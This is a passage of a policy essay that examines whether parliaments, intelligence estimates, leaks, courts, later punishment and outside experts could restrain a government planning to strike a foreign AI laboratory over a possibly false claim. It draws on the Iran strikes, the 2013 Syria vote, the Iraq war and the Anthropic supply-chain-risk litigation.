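The findings did not stop either attack, partly because the inspectors looked for evidence that Iran was building a bomb, while the United States wanted to remove Iran's ability to build one. A report that Iran was not building a bomb could not satisfy that demand, and Iran would still have its 60 percent enriched uranium even if inspectors fully monitored it. A state accused over its AI could face the same problem if its rival's real objection was to how capable that AI was.

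It is harder to know whether inspections delayed an attack. A government that held off attacking in earlier years because inspectors were counting the uranium would have had little reason to say so.

Other governments' support seems to have followed their alliances more closely than the inspectors' reports. Russia and China condemned the American strikes at the Security Council in June 2025, according to Euronews' *US defends strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at UNSC*. In the E3's March 2026 statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran*, France, Germany and Britain stressed that they had not taken part in the attack on Iran and said they had urged Iran to cooperate fully with the agency. The Center for International Policy complains that they avoided calling the attack unlawful and that Australia's prime minister backed it. The three European governments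 may have stayed out partly because they doubted the threat, but their statement does not give that as a reason.

The inspectors most clearly affected what people could reasonably believe. Grossi's reports let anyone who heard the two-week claim compare it with the judgment of an organisation that had no part in the war and had also criticised Iran. But his reports also helped the attackers. He reported that there was no evidence of a bomb and that the agency could not rule out a secret programme. Critics of the war quoted the first statement, while Israel cited the board's finding of non-compliance. Honest inspectors at an AI laboratory would probably have to report, similarly, that they had found no escaped copy but could not rule one out.

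The war did not settle the question either. In June 2026, about three months after the war began, the IAEA sent its members a report with no major changes to its assessment, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The United States and Iran then agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted. *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* quotes Grossi as saying that the agreement needed a "very strong verification system", but that his agency had "barely initiated" talks with Iran. Before the first attack, his inspectors had known where nearly all of the most dangerous uranium was, but somebody would have to find it again to carry out the agreement.

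## Which checks inside the accusing state have worked?

Inspectors could not stop the attacks on Iran because neither attacker needed their permission. A government depends more on its own legislators, intelligence officers and judges, and some of them have occasionally held it back, though not always because it was wrong. In the best-known success, a parliament stopped its government from joining a strike over an accusation that was probably true.

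### A vote before the bombing

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to join an American strike on the Syrian government and recalled Parliament. His government published a summary of its legal case and a letter from the head of the Joint Intelligence Committee, who judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. The vote was not legally binding, but Cameron immediately said he would respect it. Two days later Barack Obama announced that he would ask Congress before bombing. He dropped the plan to bomb when Russia brokered a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

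Members of Parliament had eight days, a published assessment and the memory of Iraq, which Cameron admitted had poisoned the well of public opinion. But UN inspectors later confirmed that sarin had been used, and the evidence points strongly to the Syrian government. The vote therefore shows that a parliament can stop a strike, but not that it can tell a false claim from a true one. The House of Commons had approved the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 by 412 votes to 149. The Syrian deal removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2018 Theresa May, then prime minister, joined American strikes on Syria without asking Parliament first.

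The US Congress has been easier to persuade. It passed the Tonkin resolution in two days, and in October 2002 it authorised force against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Members could read the full classified estimate on Iraqi weapons, including the dissents, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary. Fisher (2010), in *When Wars Begin*, complains that legislators have often not taken the time to check presidents' claims. He wants committees to gather information from government agencies and outside experts, and then question officials under oath, before a war begins.

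In 1973 Congress tried to regain some control by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation does not have to prove anything first, but must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw the forces after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 undermined the clause that let Congress order a withdrawal without the president's signature, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. In June 2025, five days after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the Senate rejected a resolution against further unauthorised hostilities by 53 votes to 47.

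An authorisation can also remain in force after the claim behind it has been discredited. In January 2020 the first Trump administration cited the 2002 Iraq resolution as part of its legal basis for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Congress repealed that resolution and its 1991 predecessor in the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025, but left in place the broader authorisation it had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

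### The estimate that tied a president's hands

In 2005 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. New intelligence arrived in the summer of 2007, and analysts checked whether Iran might have planted it before revising their view. That December the agencies published the conclusions of a new estimate. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons work in autumn 2003, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted by mid-2007. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side", and asked how he could have explained bombing the nuclear sites of a country that his own agencies believed had no active weapons programme.

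The agencies had tightened their rules after Iraq. A 2004 law required them to adopt standards for analysis, and directives issued in 2007 told analysts to describe how good their sources were, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. For national estimates, the heads of the agencies that collected the intelligence had to assess their own sources formally. Under that rule, a senior official would have had to explain in writing why Curveball should be believed. Even so, a footnote weakened the estimate by excluding Iran's declared uranium enrichment from the definition of a weapons programme, although enriching uranium is among the hardest parts of making a bomb. Critics complained that the headline would reassure readers too much.

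Accurate intelligence restrained Bush because he expected to have to explain himself, but it did not stop Trump from attacking Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, although his intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had told senators that Iran was not building a bomb. Analysts also need to be safe from dismissal. In May 2025 Gabbard removed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the estimates. Weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang, which Trump had used to invoke a wartime law for deportations. Gabbard's office said she was removing politics from intelligence.

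### What a leak can stop

Katharine Gun was a translator at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. On 31 January 2003 an official at its American counterpart, the NSA, sent a message asking GCHQ to help spy on UN Security Council delegations whose votes might decide whether the Council approved war with Iraq. Gun leaked the message, and The Observer published it on 2 March. She confessed within days. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in February 2004, after her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the war.

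Gun's leak exposed an attempt to win a vote, but it did not show that the claims about Iraqi weapons were false. It may have hardened some undecided delegations against Washington, though France was already threatening a veto. The United States and Britain abandoned their draft resolution on 17 March and invaded without it.

The experts' doubts about the weapons were more relevant, and some of them leaked. On 19 September 2002, three weeks before Congress voted, The Washington Post reported on page 18 that specialists questioned whether the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges.

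Leaks have done better against policies that depend on secrecy. In November 1986 a Lebanese magazine revealed that the United States was secretly selling arms to Iran. Officials had used the proceeds to arm the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, which Congress had forbidden. The scheme collapsed after the magazine's report. A public campaign for war does not need the same secrecy, and leaked doubts have to compete with the government's public statements.

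American intelligence staff can also make an official complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has another seven days to send it to Congress. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre within a week could follow this procedure and still attack before Congress had read the complaint.

### Why judges rarely review a decision for war

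American and British courts have been reluctant to rule on decisions to use force. In February 2003 a group of soldiers, parents and members of Congress sued to stop Bush from invading Iraq. A federal appeals court in Boston dismissed the case on 13 March, a week before the invasion, because events might still change and Congress was not clearly opposing the president. Cases brought after bombing had begun failed for other reasons. Judges ruled that members of Congress had no right to sue over the 1999 air war in Kosovo, and the owner of the al-Shifa factory lost because his case raised a political question. In Britain, the High Court refused in December 2002 to rule on whether existing UN resolutions allowed an attack on Iraq.

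No court appears to have reviewed a claim that a foreign state had lost control of an AI. The closest case concerns Anthropic, an American company that sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems.

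Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and that its stated reasons "appear pretextual". She relied partly on the record of how officials had made the decision:

- Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. The four-page memorandum that justified it was dated the following Monday.
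- Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern before the announcement.
- The memorandum's author, Emil Michael, told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from model updates. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems.
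- Michael was also negotiating the contract. Under the Pentagon's own rules, a different official should have assessed the risk.

This is close to Gibbs's test for pretexts of war. Lin could apply it within six months because the government had to hand over its records. She also cited an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal, though she said her conclusion did not depend on it.

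But on 25 September a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that this broader 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on how its product is used.

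The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin found that the government had shown no urgent need to act before hearing from Anthropic, but the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could exclude the company before hearing from it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

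Neither ruling concerns an escaped AI or the use of force, and a foreign laboratory would find it much harder to get a court to hear its case. Anthropic could invoke constitutional rights and laws that required the Pentagon to give reasons. A foreign laboratory would probably have neither, and its government could not make the accusing state produce its records. The accusing government would also tell judges that the evidence was beyond their understanding. At a July hearing, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

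### Punishment after the war

Fisher traces misleading presidential statements about war to 1846, when President James Polk told Congress that Mexico had "shed the blood of our fellow-citizens on our own soil". The fighting took place on disputed land that, in Fisher's view, did not belong to the United States. Congress declared war two days after Polk's message. Abraham Lincoln, then a new congressman, demanded to know the exact spot where the blood was shed. In January 1848 the House censured Polk by 85 votes to 81 for starting the war unnecessarily and unconstitutionally. A month later the peace treaty gave the United States California and much of what is now its south-west.

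In July 2009 a House subcommittee held a hearing on a bill that would have made it a crime for presidents and officials to "knowingly and willfully" mislead Congress or the public to win support for using force. Fisher thinks the framers of the Constitution would have been pleased with the bill, but Congress never passed it.

Because the bill targeted deliberate lies, it would have covered few of Fisher's own examples. In 1898 President William McKinley relayed a naval board's finding that a mine had sunk the battleship Maine in Havana harbour. The board had not consulted the Navy's chief engineer, who suspected an explosion inside the ship, and a study for Admiral Hyman Rickover in the 1970s supported his view. But McKinley may well have believed the board, which blamed nobody for the mine. Fisher criticises Harry Truman mainly for entering the Korean War without asking Congress, and North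 Korea really had invaded. The bill would also not have covered Johnson's honest mistake on 4 August 1964.

Prosecutors have punished officials for misleading Congress about foreign policy. After the Iran-Contra affair, an independent counsel prosecuted several officials for false testimony, but in December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, including a former defense secretary.

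Nobody has been prosecuted in the United States or Britain for the false claims that led to the invasion of Iraq. In the nearest case, a jury convicted Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, in 2007 of lying to investigators about a leak that exposed a CIA officer. Her husband, the former ambassador Joseph Wilson, had publicly disputed the uranium claim. Bush commuted Libby's prison sentence, and Trump later pardoned him. In 2017 the English High Court blocked an attempt to prosecute Tony Blair because English law has no crime of aggression.

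### How much would survive an AI emergency?

| Check | How long it took | What else it needed | What would be left in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in parliament | 8 days over Syria | A published assessment and a government willing to obey | Nothing before an overnight strike |
| Intelligence estimate | Several months over Iran | Several kinds of source, and analysts with secure jobs | A hurried summary, perhaps of one intercepted message |
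| Leak | A month from the NSA's request to publication | A document and a newspaper free to print it | An hour to send it, but little time to show that it is genuine |
| Court order | 27 days to Lin's first order for Anthropic | Somebody with the right to sue, and the government's records | Almost nothing before the strike |
| Punishment | Nearly 20 months for Polk's censure | Proof that the official knew the claim was false | Plenty of time, though the strike may destroy the evidence |

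In a temporary first order, Lin wrote that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Four weeks was quick for a court, but only a slower danger, such as an unfinished training run, would leave that much time.

Secrecy makes the shortage of time worse because fewer people can object. If each person who sees the evidence has a 10 percent chance of raising the alarm before the attack, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent when ten people see it (1 − 0.9^10) and 27 percent when three do. The real figures would probably be lower, since frightened colleagues tend to reassure one another.

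The checks also differ in how much harm they would do if the emergency were real. Compulsory votes and court hearings would delay a justified response as much as an unjustified one. Written dissent and later punishment would cause little delay, though an official who feared prison might hesitate to give a true but uncertain warning. Leaks need not cause delay either, but they can expose a source or warn the accused state.

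### When the accuser is an autocracy

Most of these checks depend on people who can defy the government without going to prison. On 21 February 2022 Putin questioned his senior officials on television about recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and scolded his foreign intelligence chief for stumbling over the answer. The next day the upper house of Russia's parliament unanimously authorised the use of troops abroad. In March Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. Russia had a legislature, an intelligence service and courts, but none was independent enough to reject Putin's reasons for war.

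Some dissent remains possible in an autocracy. Weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, a retired Russian general, Leonid Ivashov, publicly argued that Russia faced no critical outside threat. Officials can also privately warn an autocrat that a war will go badly, which may influence him more than a warning that his pretext is false. Otherwise, the people best placed to test the claim are abroad. Foreign researchers can look for a spreading AI. An ally can withhold bases or votes at the UN, but an autocracy that needs neither can largely ignore both allies and researchers.

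### Could the experts refuse to go along?

AI developers and government AI institutes could make a false claim less credible by declining to support it. They often could not say that it was false, because they would not have the foreign laboratory's records. They could still say that they had seen no evidence of a spreading AI system, or that the government had not asked them to look.

Objections from government experts did not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq. In early 2003 the Foreign Office's legal advisers thought that invading without a new UN resolution would be unlawful. The attorney general overruled them, and one adviser, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. The public did not see the key part of her resignation letter until 2005. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both belong to government departments, so political leaders could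 leave the two bodies' experts out of a crisis meeting or quote one convenient sentence from a long assessment.

Companies have more freedom to speak but a lot to lose. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the label and with a law that could have forced it to supply the Pentagon on his terms. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The company told the appeals court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That dispute was about contract terms, but a developer asked to support a claim about a foreign rival would remember it.

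A government could also ask another company. Fortune reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Some developers might be glad to see a foreign competitor's data centre destroyed, so their endorsement should count for little.

Individual experts may be harder to control than their employers. Four days after Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting the company. Retired military officers and 149 former judges also supported it. In an AI emergency, outside experts could organise this quickly only if someone let them see the evidence.
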